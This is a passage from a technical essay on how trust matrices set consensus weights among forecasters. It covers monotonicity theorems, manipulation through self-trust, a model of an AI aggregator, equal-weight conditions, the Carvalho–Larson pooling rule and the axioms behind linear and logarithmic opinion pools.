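| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When B puts more trust in C, C's weight rises from 0.095 to 0.118, but A's rises more, from 0.587 to 0.647, because C places nearly all of its trust in A. If A, B and C forecast 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the consensus rises from 0.716 to 0.735, even though C's forecast is the lowest. The theorem guarantees that C gains weight, but not that the consensus moves towards C's forecast.

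In a very large network, a shift in trust barely changes the weight of most third parties. Chien and colleagues added a link from Yahoo's home page to the Berkeley computer science department in a crawl of 61 million pages, and 8,119 pages accounted for 99.94 per cent of the resulting change in PageRank. This is partly because PageRank has a fixed chance of jumping to a random page at every step, so it soon makes little difference where the process started. A group of forecasters has no such jumps unless its members spread some of their trust over everyone.

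### Why nobody overtakes the forecaster who gains trust

Since others may gain too, a higher weight does not by itself secure j's place in the order. The proof of the second theorem compares j with each other member k. Let flow(j, k) be the probability that the process, starting at j, reaches k before returning to j. Chien and colleagues show that

w_j / w_k = flow(k, j) / flow(j, k).

When i moves trust to j, a process that starts at k becomes no less likely to reach j before returning to k, and one that starts at j becomes no more likely to reach k before returning to j. The ratio w_j / w_k therefore cannot fall for any member k. This is stronger than the theorem, because it means nobody gains proportionally more than j. In the last example, A gained more weight than C in absolute terms, but A's weight grew by 10 per cent and C's by 24 per cent.

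Boldi, Luongo and Vigna (2017), in *Rank Monotonicity in Centrality Measures*, call the two properties score monotonicity and rank monotonicity. They consider the second rather weak, since a rule that always gives everyone the same score, such as equal weighting, satisfies it. They therefore define a strict version, in which j must also end up with a higher score than everyone it was tied with, and prove that PageRank satisfies it.

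Consensus weights satisfy the strict version if every share of trust is positive. If some shares are zero, equality is possible. Suppose that i moves trust from m to j, and m gives all of its own trust to j. The process would have reached j one step later anyway, so the ratio of j's weight to anyone else's except m's stays the same.

### Several changes at once

If several members each move trust to j, the theorem applies to one of them at a time, and j gains at every step as long as the intermediate matrices are regular. But the theorem does not cover a member who raises two shares at once:

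| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A after | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

C's weight falls from 0.407 to 0.368, even though A trusts C more than before and nobody trusts C less. This happens because A has also withdrawn most of its trust from B, who was passing it on to C, and has given most of the withdrawn trust to itself.

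This affects groups that compute trust from errors, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do. If one model's error decreases on every member's test data, its share rises in every row while all other shares shrink, so its consensus weight must rise. If two models improve at once, either might lose weight.

### When trust must be mutual

On some social networks, two people can connect only by mutual agreement, so a new link runs both ways. Boldi, Furia and Vigna (2022), in *Spectral Rank Monotonicity on Undirected Networks*, show that both theorems then fail for PageRank. In terms of trust, each member splits a fixed share evenly among its contacts and spreads the rest over the whole group. However large that share is, as long as it is below 100%, there are networks in which a new link lowers the score of one of the two members it connects, and others in which one of them falls behind someone it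 used to outrank.

The loser in their construction starts with a single contact. That contact has only one other contact, so it gives the loser half of the trust it places in its contacts. The loser then links to a member of a large, close-knit group and gives this new partner half of the trust it places in its own contacts. The new partner has many contacts, so it gives little trust back.

The problem also occurs in real data. Boldi and colleagues took a network of about two million film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and tested the effect of adding a link between two actors. About 4 per cent of the pairs they sampled produced a violation. For example, Yasuhiro Tsushima's score would fall if he made a two-person film with Meryl Streep. The sample included pairs of top-ranked and low-ranked actors chosen in search of violations, so the rate for ordinary pairs may differ.

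In a connected network where members divide all their trust equally among their contacts, two members who form a new link both gain weight. A member with d contacts in a network of m links has a weight of d/(2m), and forming a new link raises this to (d + 1)/(2m + 2).

With unequal shares, an increase in mutual trust can lower one side's weight even in a group of three. If B and C in the running example each move 0.1 of their trust from themselves to the other, C's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.209 but B's falls from 0.311 to 0.3. B has more weight than C, so the 0.1 that B gives carries more weight than the 0.1 it gets back.

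In the film network, no link hurt both of the actors it joined. Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures*, have since proved that under PageRank at least one of the two linked nodes always gains, provided that every score is positive.

A short argument gives nearly the same result for any regular trust matrix. Let R_B and R_C be the average times the process takes to return to either B or C when it starts at B and at C, respectively. Then w_BR_B + w_CR_C = 1. If B and C move trust to each other without raising any other shares, neither return time can rise, so the two weights cannot both fall.

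### Self-trust and manipulation

Forecasters also choose how much to trust themselves. To isolate the effect, let s_i be i's self-trust and divide the rest of its row by 1 − s_i. This gives a matrix C of relative trust in others, with zeros on the diagonal and rows that sum to one. Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, split the trust matrix in this way. For member j, the equation w = wT becomes

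w_j(1 − s_j) = Σ w_i(1 − s_i)C_ij, summing over all members i.

The numbers w_i(1 − s_i) therefore solve the consensus equation for C. If everyone's trust leads, directly or through others, to everyone else, that solution is unique up to scale. Let u be the version that sums to one, which gives the weights when only trust in others counts. Then

w_i is proportional to u_i / (1 − s_i).

In the running example u is about (0.414, 0.316, 0.271). C ends up with only 0.2 because it reports the lowest self-trust. It can change this without persuading anyone. Suppose C raises its self-trust and divides the rest between A and B in the same proportions as before:

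| C's self-trust | C's weight | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.687 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.645 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.542 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.461 |
| 0.99 | 0.952 | 0.323 |

C can pull the consensus as close as it likes to its own forecast of 0.3 by raising its self-trust toward one. Each time C halves the gap between its self-trust and one, its weight doubles relative to everyone else's. The others have the same incentive, but if everyone halves their own gap, the weights stay the same and the group takes longer to agree.

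An organiser can stop members from gaining weight through reported self-trust by ignoring it and using u. The consensus in the example is then 0.643. No member can have more than half of the weight, because the process is never at the same member two steps in a row. C can still redirect its trust towards whoever returns it fastest, but giving all of it to A would raise C's weight only from 0.271 to 0.273. However, the group loses whatever honest forecasters know about the quality of their own work. With two forecasters, u always weights them equally.

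Ignoring self-trust also does not prevent alliances. If B and C put all their trust in each other, they form a closed group, so each gets half of the weight and A gets none.

A milder remedy is to cap reported self-trust. With a cap of 0.5, a forecaster can at most double its weight relative to the others, compared with reporting zero. The organiser could instead calculate self-trust from each forecaster's past errors on questions it did not choose or train on. This seems the best option where such questions exist, because it keeps the information in self-trust without letting forecasters set the value themselves.

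Letting the group adjust self-trust by itself creates a different problem, because weight accumulates at the top. Jia and colleagues model people who take their influence over the last issue as their self-trust for the next, a habit Friedkin had found evidence for. *On the Analysis of the DeGroot-Friedkin Model with Dynamic Relative Interaction Matrices* (2017) sets out how the self-trust formula gives the update in this model. After many issues the starting levels of self-trust no longer matter, so the effect of C's boasting would fade. The final weights follow the order of u, but in the running example they settle at about 0.542, 0.254 and 0.204, which gives A a majority that it does not have under u.

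### Adding one source that everyone trusts

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Schweitzer's work to study a larger change: adding an AI system that averages people's beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each person i moves a share β_i of their trust to this system. In each round, its new output is ρ times its old output plus 1 − ρ times the average of people's current beliefs, weighted by training weights α. It has no information of its own and starts from the α-weighted average of the original beliefs.

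They prove that the original beliefs have consensus weights

(α + zT) / (1 + z₁ + … + z_K), where z = (1 − ρ)α(I − (I − D)T)⁻¹

and D is the diagonal matrix of the shares β_i. The entry z_i is the average number of visits that the random process makes to person i for each visit to the aggregator.

Take the running example with every β_i and ρ equal to 0.5:

| Aggregator | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Consensus |
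|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.311 | 0.200 | 0.687 |
| Trained evenly on all three | 0.414 | 0.319 | 0.267 | 0.644 |
| Trained only on A | 0.747 | 0.153 | 0.100 | 0.794 |

The three forecasters change their trust in the same way in both cases. Who gains weight depends on the training weights, just as A gained most from B's trust in C when C relied on A.

Acemoglu and colleagues then ask when an aggregator brings the consensus closer to the simple average, which is their benchmark because everyone starts with equally good information. They consider a majority and a minority whose members mostly listen to their own side. Without an aggregator, the majority gets more weight than its share of the population. If it is twice the size of the minority, it makes up 2/3 of the population, but its weight approaches 0.8 as the two sides listen to each other less. An aggregator that puts more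 than 0.8 of its training weight on the majority always moves the consensus further from the simple average. Favouring the minority can help, but if people rely on the aggregator lightly, it helps only when the two sides are moderately separated.

The main theorem concerns how the aggregator's speed affects the choice of training weights that improve the consensus at every level of reliance on the aggregator and across a wide range of separation. Essentially no such weights exist when ρ is below some threshold, which is at least one half, but a range of them exists above it. The formula suggests why, since z shrinks to zero and the consensus weights approach α as ρ approaches one. An aggregator trained in proportion to population then comes close to the simple average whatever the network looks like. An aggregator that updates quickly keeps taking in beliefs that the network has already distorted.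 The test is demanding because a choice of α fails if it does harm in even one of these situations, so a fast aggregator can still help in a particular network that its designer knows well.

Another version of the model has two topics, and each group has information about only one of them. Each topic has its own local aggregator, which trains only on the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local aggregators improve the consensus on both topics, and replacing them with one global aggregator that uses the same training weights for both worsens the consensus on at least one. The result requires the designer to know in advance which group is informed, which is already much of the problem of choosing weights.

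## Proofs about equal weighting: when trust leads back to the simple average

Consensus iteration ends at the simple average of the original forecasts when all forecasters receive the same total trust, including the trust they place in themselves. Each of the K forecasters has one unit of trust to give out, so equal totals mean that each receives one unit. Every column of the trust matrix then sums to one, as every row already does, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic.

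### The condition and its converse

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove in one line that this condition is sufficient. Put a weight of 1/K for everyone into the right-hand side of w = wT. For forecaster j it becomes

(T₁j + … + T_Kj) / K,

which is j's average trust. If column j sums to one, this equals 1/K. Equal weights therefore solve the equation, and they are the consensus weights if the equation has only one solution.

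Conversely, if the consensus weights are all 1/K, the equation for j becomes 1/K = (sum of column j)/K, so column j must sum to one. When the consensus weights are unique, they are therefore equal if and only if all forecasters receive the same average trust. In other groups, consensus weights and average trust can rank forecasters differently.

If the columns sum to one, the mean of the current forecasts never changes, but the group may still not agree. The columns sum to one for the two forecasters who swap forecasts forever, whose mean stays at 0.6, and for the two pairs who settle at 0.8 and 0.2, whose overall mean stays at 0.5.

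*Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging* (Xiao and Boyd, 2004) studies networks of machines that can each exchange numbers only with their neighbours. It shows that the iteration takes every set of starting values to its simple average if and only if each row and column of T sums to one and all eigenvalues of T, apart from a single 1, are below one in absolute value. The theorem allows negative weights. For non-negative weights, *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (2023) restates the condition as requiring that T be doubly stochastic and that some power of T have only positive entries.

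### Equal weights from unequal trust

If every model does equally well on every owner's test data, the scheme of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gives each model a share of 1/K and returns the simple average after one round. They point out that trust need not be uniform for the weights to be equal. This group has strong preferences:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
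| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All three trust themselves most. A trusts B three times as much as C, B prefers C to A by the same factor, and C prefers A to B. The preferences run in a circle and cancel out, so every column sums to one. With the usual forecasts, the positions change but their mean does not:

| Round | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
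| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.552 | 0.585 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.622 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.6 |

The mean opinion can stay the same even if the forecasters never agree. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each member repeatedly updates their opinion, giving a fixed weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to the group's current opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) proves that if λ is the same for everyone and the trust matrix is doubly stochastic, the final opinions have the same mean as the original ones. With λ = 0.5, the three forecasters above settle at about 0.797, 0.577 and 0.426, which still average 0.6.

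Symmetric trust is a special case in which the members of every pair give each other the same share. Column j then has the same entries as row j, so it also sums to one. In a group of two, equal weights require symmetric trust, but the table above shows that larger groups can get equal weights without it.

A designer can build symmetric trust into a network. Xiao and Boyd describe one method, in which two neighbours give each other a share of 1/n, where n is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each member keeps whatever is left. Suppose A and C talk only to B. Then A and B give each other 1/2, as do B and C, so A and C each keep 1/2 and B keeps nothing. All three have equal weight, even though only B talks to both of the others.

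### Symmetric ties, unequal weights

The result changes if A, B and C instead each give equal shares of trust to themselves and every contact. The ties are still mutual, but B has more contacts than A, so A gives B 1/2 while B gives A only 1/3. The weights become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

More generally, let S_ij be the strength of the tie between i and j, with S_ij = S_ji, and let d_i be the sum of i's ties, including any tie to itself. If members divide their trust in proportion to tie strength, then T_ij = S_ij/d_i. In a connected group, the solution of w = wT is

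w_i = d_i / (d₁ + … + d_K).

To check this, we multiply w_i by T_ij. The d_i cancels, leaving S_ij/(d₁ + … + d_K), which stays the same when i and j are swapped. Hence w_iT_ij = w_jT_ji, and summing over all i gives w_j on the right, because row j of T sums to one. The weights are therefore equal only if all members have the same total tie strength.

An online textbook section, *Random walks on graphs and application to PageRank*, gives an example of a group of five whose total tie strengths are 9, 15, 13, 12 and 17. Their weights are about 0.14, 0.23, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.26. Member 1 gives 89 per cent of its trust to member 2, who gives 53 per cent of its own trust to member 1, although both shares come from the same tie of strength 8.

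These weights need not reflect anyone's skill. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) argues that people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, so a person's influence depends on connections as well as accuracy. Members can offset the effect of connections by trusting popular contacts less. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) examines how influence changes when trust depends on how many ties each contact has. If A, B and C each count a tie to themselves and trust each contact in inverse proportion to its number of ties, their weights are about 0.326, 0.348 and 0.326, much closer to equal than 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

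A group can also correct for unequal weights without changing anyone's trust. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* describes a designer who calculates the weights in advance and has each member divide its starting value by K times its weight. In the running example, where the weights are 22/45, 14/45 and 9/45, the forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.614, 0.643 and 0.5, and the group agrees on 0.6, the simple average of the original forecasts. This method is useful for sensors that cannot all report to one place, but a forecasting organiser who has all the forecasts can simply average them.

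### When closeness determines trust

The tie formula also explains why the middle forecaster gained weight in the Californian conservation scheme. With forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are proportional to the total closeness scores of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1. That scheme computes trust once, whereas *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) and a later scheme by Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi recompute it in every round.

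Carvalho and Larson wanted to let experts revise their trust as opinions change, and to spare them from revealing their forecasts or identities to one another. Their rule therefore uses only the forecasts. In each round, the share that expert i gives to expert j is proportional to

1 / (ε + D_ij),

where D_ij is the root-mean-square difference between their current probabilities and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For an event that either happens or does not, D_ij is just the difference between the two forecasts. Experts always give themselves the largest share, or a joint largest one, because their distance from themselves is zero.

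When trust changes between rounds, the final weights come from the product of all the rounds' matrices. Păun notes that the group reaches consensus if this product approaches a matrix with identical rows. The common row then contains the weights of the original forecasts. *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010) shows that the limit is the simple average if every round's matrix is doubly stochastic, because no round then changes the mean. Carvalho and Larson's matrices are generally not doubly stochastic.

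In their example, three experts give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2, with ε = 0.01. In the first round, expert 1 gives itself a weight of 0.975 and the others 0.011 and 0.014, so its forecast moves only from 0.9 to about 0.881. As the forecasts approach one another, every weight approaches 1/3. Carvalho and Larson describe all opinions as equally weighted in the result. But the experts agree on 0.3175, whereas the mean of their original forecasts is 0.3833.

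The shares become equal only when the current forecasts are almost identical. By then the weights hardly matter, because most of the movement has already happened. Suppose that experts 2 and 3 have met at 0.2 and expert 1 has come down to 0.75, so the mean is still 0.3833. Expert 1 now gives the other two about 0.034 of its trust in total. Together they give expert 1 only about 0.018, because each gives nearly half of its trust to the other. In the next round expert 1 falls by 0.019 and the others rise by 0.005 each, so the mean drops to 0.3803, and it falls further in the following rounds.

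Expert 1's original forecast of 0.9 therefore has less than a third of the weight in the consensus of 0.3175. Its weight is at most about 0.315, which would require all the remaining weight to go to the lowest forecast, 0.05. A much larger ε would bring the result closer to the simple average, because the distances would barely affect the shares.

### Completing the convergence proof

Carvalho and Larson's proof that the experts always reach a consensus has a gap. They show that the largest disagreement never grows from one round to the next, and conclude that it must approach zero. But it could shrink every round and still approach a positive number, as the sequence 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001, ... approaches 0.5.

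The missing step is a lower bound on the shares. D_ij is at most 1, so each share is at least 1/(1 + ε) before scaling. None exceeds 1/ε, so an expert's n unscaled shares add up to at most n/ε. After scaling, every share is at least

ε / (n(1 + ε)).

Any two experts therefore have at least this much weight in common on each of the n forecasts, or ε/(1 + ε) in total. Only the rest of their weight can keep them apart, so each round multiplies the largest disagreement by at most

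1 − ε/(1 + ε) = 1/(1 + ε).

This factor is less than one and does not change between rounds, so the disagreement approaches zero and the theorem holds. With ε = 0.01, the gap shrinks by at least about 1 per cent per round. In the first round of the example, it shrinks by about 4 per cent.

### The scoring-rule argument

Carvalho and Larson use the quadratic scoring rule to explain why experts should trust those who agree with them. The rule gives an expert a score of 2f_e − Σf_k² when outcome e occurs, where f_k is the probability the expert reported for outcome k. An expert who believes f_i maximises their expected score by reporting f_i. Reporting a colleague's forecast f_j instead would lower that expected score by the squared distance between f_i and f_j.

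For instance, an expert who believes the probability is 0.9 expects a score of 0.82 from reporting 0.9, 0.64 from reporting 0.6 and 0.10 from reporting 0.3. The expert would therefore rather submit a colleague's forecast of 0.6 than another's forecast of 0.3. Carvalho and Larson prove that their rule always ranks colleagues in this order of preference.

The argument justifies the order of the shares but not their size, since any share that falls with distance would produce the same order. It also doesn't explain why the expert should average at all, because experts maximize their expected score by reporting their own belief. Finally, it assumes that the expert judges every colleague by its present belief. An expert who suspects that a distant colleague knows more has a reason to change that belief, and the scoring rule doesn't discourage this.

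### A test on football forecasts

Carvalho and Larson tested their rule on forecasts of 267 National Football League games from the 2005–06 season. The forecasts came from ProbabilityFootball, a free contest with 519 participants and an average of about 432 forecasts per game, scored with a version of the quadratic scoring rule. Carvalho and Larson set ε to 0.0001 and compared their rule with the simple average and a 1986 method by Barlow, Mensing and Smiriga, in which an expert's weight falls as the distance between their opinion and the one furthest from it grows.

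The last column below follows from the published means and standard deviations. The absolute error is the probability that a pool gave to the losing team.

| Pool | Favourites that won | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and Larson | 69.29% | 0.4115 | 0.2022 |
| Simple average | 67.42% | 0.4176 | 0.2027 |
| Barlow and colleagues | 68.54% | 0.4295 | 0.2051 |

Carvalho and Larson report that their method has a statistically significant advantage over the simple average in absolute error, with p-values below 0.0001. They attribute this to the simple average giving too much weight to extreme opinions.

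The evidence for better forecasts is weaker than this suggests. The percentages correspond to 185 and 180 correct favourites, a difference of five games in one season. Absolute error also rewards overconfidence. If a team has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a forecast of 60 per cent has an expected absolute error of 0.48, but a forecast of 100 per cent has a lower expected error of 0.40. Squared error, which the contest used, does not have this flaw, and it reduces the advantage over the simple average from about 1.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Much of the reported gain therefore seems to come from more extreme forecasts.

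### What equal weights reveal about trust

Equal consensus weights rule out a shared ranking of the forecasters. If everyone trusted A at least as much as B, and someone trusted A more, A would receive more total trust than B, so their columns could not both sum to one.

Equal weights leave most of the trust shares undetermined. Twenty forecasters can choose 380 of their 400 shares freely, since each row must sum to one. Equal weights impose 19 further restrictions, which leaves 361 shares free. They also don't determine how quickly the group agrees. Xiao and Boyd compared four symmetric designs that all lead to the simple average in a random network of 50 members. Cutting the error to about 37 per cent of its size took from about 10 to 34 rounds, depending on the design.

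Equal weights do not even show that the forecasters respect one another:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A and B give C almost no trust, but C still has a third of the weight because it gives them almost none either. A member's self-trust appears in both its row and its column, so under the column condition each member receives as much trust from the others as it gives them. If C gave A and B 0.25 each and kept 0.5 for itself, its weight would fall to 1/11.

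Weights can also be far from equal when average trust is nearly equal. In the earlier example, A and B gave 0.001 of their trust to C and D, who gave 0.003 of theirs to A and B, and A and B together ended up with three quarters of the weight. If each pair splits the rest of its trust evenly between its own members, average trust is 0.2505 for A and B and 0.2495 for C and D. Each average differs from 0.25 by only 0.0005. Dividing that difference by 0.004, which is one minus the second eigenvalue, gives 0.125, the amount by which each member's weight differs from 0.25.

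Outsiders who see only the forecasts should also be careful about inferring how members trust one another from a consensus that equals the simple average. The similarity scheme turns forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into exactly 0.6, their simple average, even though its weights are unequal, because the two outer forecasts are equally far from the middle one. An organiser may also impose equal weights because of the simple average's forecasting record, without asking members whom they trust.

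## Proofs comparing linear averaging with other pooling rules

Consensus weights determine how much each forecast counts, but not which formula combines the forecasts. In the running example, the forecasts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with weights 22/45, 14/45 and 9/45. Their weighted linear average is 0.687. Averaging their log-odds with the same weights gives a probability of 0.737, and their weighted median is 0.6. The main formal argument for linear averaging is a theorem about questions with at least three possible answers.

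### Why three outcomes force a weighted average

Suppose that a group forecasts which of several mutually exclusive outcomes will happen, and that its pooling rule meets two conditions:

- The group's probability for an outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for that outcome.
- If every member gives an outcome a probability of zero, so does the group.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981 in a slightly different setting, that with three or more outcomes only linear opinion pools qualify. The weights must also be the same for every outcome, although the first condition alone allows any formula, and even a different one for each outcome.

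Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a full proof. It compares two sets of forecasts for outcomes a, b and c, where X is the list of the members' probabilities for a, and Y is their list for b:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | X | Y | 1 − X − Y |
| Second set | 0 | X + Y | 1 − X − Y |

Let f_a, f_b and f_c be the formulas for the three outcomes. The group's probabilities must sum to one in both rows. The entry for c is the same in both, so the other two entries must have the same total. In the second row, a contributes nothing, because everyone gives it zero. Hence

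f_a(X) + f_b(Y) = f_b(X + Y).

Setting Y to zero shows that f_a and f_b are the same formula. The choice of outcomes was arbitrary, so the same formula f applies to every outcome, and f(X) + f(Y) = f(X + Y). This is Cauchy's functional equation, and it implies that f is a sum of separate contributions, one from each member. Multiplying a member's probability by any positive rational number multiplies that member's contribution by the same number. Contributions are never negative, so they cannot fall as the probability rises, and this extends the proportionality to irrational multiples. Each member's contribution is therefore a linear function of their probability. The slope for member i is the weight w_i, and the weights sum to one because the group's probabilities do.

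The argument needs a third outcome to hold fixed while probability moves between the other two, so it doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes. The only remaining requirement is that the group's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to one, which both the median and the average of log-odds satisfy. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, acknowledge that a wide variety of nonlinear methods satisfy the conditions in this case. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a linear pool for a single yes-or-no question like the running example.

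With three outcomes the median fails:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The medians sum to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 makes them sum to 1, but the group's probability for a then depends on the forecasts for b and c.

The original theorem assumes that the group pools opinions on every combination of outcomes. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* extends it to groups that consider only some of them, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, restate the extension in terms of logical propositions. They use a somewhat stronger condition on unanimous certainty and exclude very small sets of questions, as well as nested sets, in which each claim implies the next. The smallest nested set is a single yes-or-no question. A larger one contains "warming will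 exceed 3 degrees", "it will exceed 2 degrees" and "it will exceed 1 degree", together with their negations. A group can take the median on each threshold without contradicting itself, because if every member's probabilities are in the right order, the medians are too.

### Arguments about the two conditions

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives two practical reasons to pool each event separately. A panel can work through its questions one at a time, and nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. McConway proved that pooling each event separately is equivalent to the second property, that an event's pooled probability does not depend on which other events are considered.

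They argue that there seems to be no reason why the group's probability for a composite event, such as "snow or wind", should depend only on what members think of that event, when they also have opinions about snow and about wind. The condition also prevents the group from trusting different people on different subjects. Suppose one member forecasts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for outcomes a, b and c, and another forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the group follows the first member on a and the second on b, it gives each of those outcomes 0.6, for a total of 1.2, which exceeds 1.

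According to Wagner, dropping the condition on zeros only allows the group to mix in a fixed distribution that no member holds and to use some negative weights. One permitted rule for three outcomes subtracts a single member's probability from one and halves the result. If that member forecasts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the group's forecast is 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, which reverses the member's ranking of the outcomes. The weights cannot be negative if the group's probability for an outcome must never fall when members' probabilities for it rise.

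People usually state probabilities on a finite scale, such as multiples of 0.1, and an average may fall between the points on that scale, as the average of 0.3 and 0.4 does. *Realistic opinion aggregation* shows that if the group must use the same scale as its members, the only rule that meets the two conditions is dictatorship, in which the group always copies one member. A group can avoid this result by reporting its forecast on a finer scale.

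### Agreement about independence

Two events are independent if learning that one happened would not change the probability of the other. A linear pool can lose this property even when every member accepts it. Suppose that two forecasters consider whether Spain will have a dry summer and whether a Kenyan will win a certain marathon, and both treat the two events as unrelated:

| | Dry summer | Kenyan winner | Both |
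|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Second forecaster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

If the pooled events were independent, the last entry would be 0.25. But the group's probability of a Kenyan winner rises from 0.5 to 0.82 once it learns that the summer was dry. Robert Laddaga raised this objection against Lehrer in 1977, arguing that people usually decide on theoretical grounds which events are independent, before they assign any probabilities, so a pooling rule should respect those judgments.

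Lehrer and Wagner reply first with a theorem. If a rule must meet the two earlier conditions for at least three outcomes, and must also preserve every independence on which all members agree, then it is a dictatorship. The proof takes any member d with a positive weight w and gives the group these forecasts:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone else | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

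Let u be "s₁ or s₂" and t be "s₂ or s₃". Every member is certain of either u or t, so the two are independent for every member. The first characterization theorem makes the group's rule a weighted average. It gives u a probability of 1 − w/2, t a probability of 1/2 + w/2, and both together 1/2. Independence requires

(1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2,

which holds only if w is 0 or 1. Since w is positive, d has all the weight. This case relies on certainty, but Lehrer and Wagner show that with four or more outcomes the same argument works without it. One member can give four outcomes 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, while the others give them 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9.

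Not all the conditions can be kept, and they give up the preservation of independence because, they argue, most independence is accidental. When people estimate each horse's chance of winning a race, one person's numbers may happen to make "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins". That person never formed the view that these events are independent, would probably not care to hear about it, and has no reason to want the group to preserve it.

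The reply suits horse races better than the dry summer and the marathon, which both forecasters have good reason to treat as unrelated. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that independence can matter in advance, as with repeated trials, and that averaging may then produce puzzling results. Dietrich and List argue that a group should preserve independence that reflects how events are caused, but need not preserve independence that is coincidental.

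The pooled correlation makes sense if the group thinks one of the two forecasters has the right probabilities but does not know which. A dry summer then favours the first forecaster by nine to one, and the first forecaster also expected a Kenyan winner. The probability of a Kenyan winner therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.82 because the group has learned which forecaster is more likely to be right, even if rain has no effect on runners.

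Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, cite a stronger objection by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, who argue that if a group's members agree that two events are independent but their averaged probabilities make the events dependent, the group will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The averaged probabilities cannot cause such a loss by themselves, because they still obey the laws of probability. The group would need some further commitment, such as continuing to bet as if the events were independent.

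### Evidence before or after pooling

Suppose the members of a group all see the same new evidence and interpret it in the same way. They can pool their forecasts and then update the result, or each update their own forecast and then pool. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, credits the idea to a 1964 study by Madansky.

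Linear pools lack this property. Suppose two forecasters with equal weight give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence is four times as likely if the event happens as if it does not. Updating multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by this likelihood ratio of 4.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5, updated to 0.80 |
| Update first | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

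The gap can determine whether a group is legally liable. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company board that is liable if its collective probability that a product would injure people is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the board is liable under one calculation but not the other. Dietrich and List add that someone who controls when the evidence comes out could steer the result.

The logarithmic pool removes the discrepancy. For a yes-or-no question it averages the forecasters' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability. For several outcomes, it multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome s after raising each to the power of that member's weight:

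p(s) = c × p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × p_K(s)^w_K.

The constant c makes the group's probabilities sum to one. In the example, the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 have odds of 4 and 1/4, so the pooled odds are 1. The evidence multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the pooled probability to 0.80. If the forecasters update first, their odds are 16 and 1, and the pooled odds are the square root of 16 × 1, or 4, which again gives 0.80. In general, shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and the weighted average of the log-odds rises by that amount because the weights sum to one.

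No equally simple theorem singles out this pool. Dietrich and List point out that some rules whose weights vary with the forecasts are also externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity, and that the further conditions that exclude these rules are technical.

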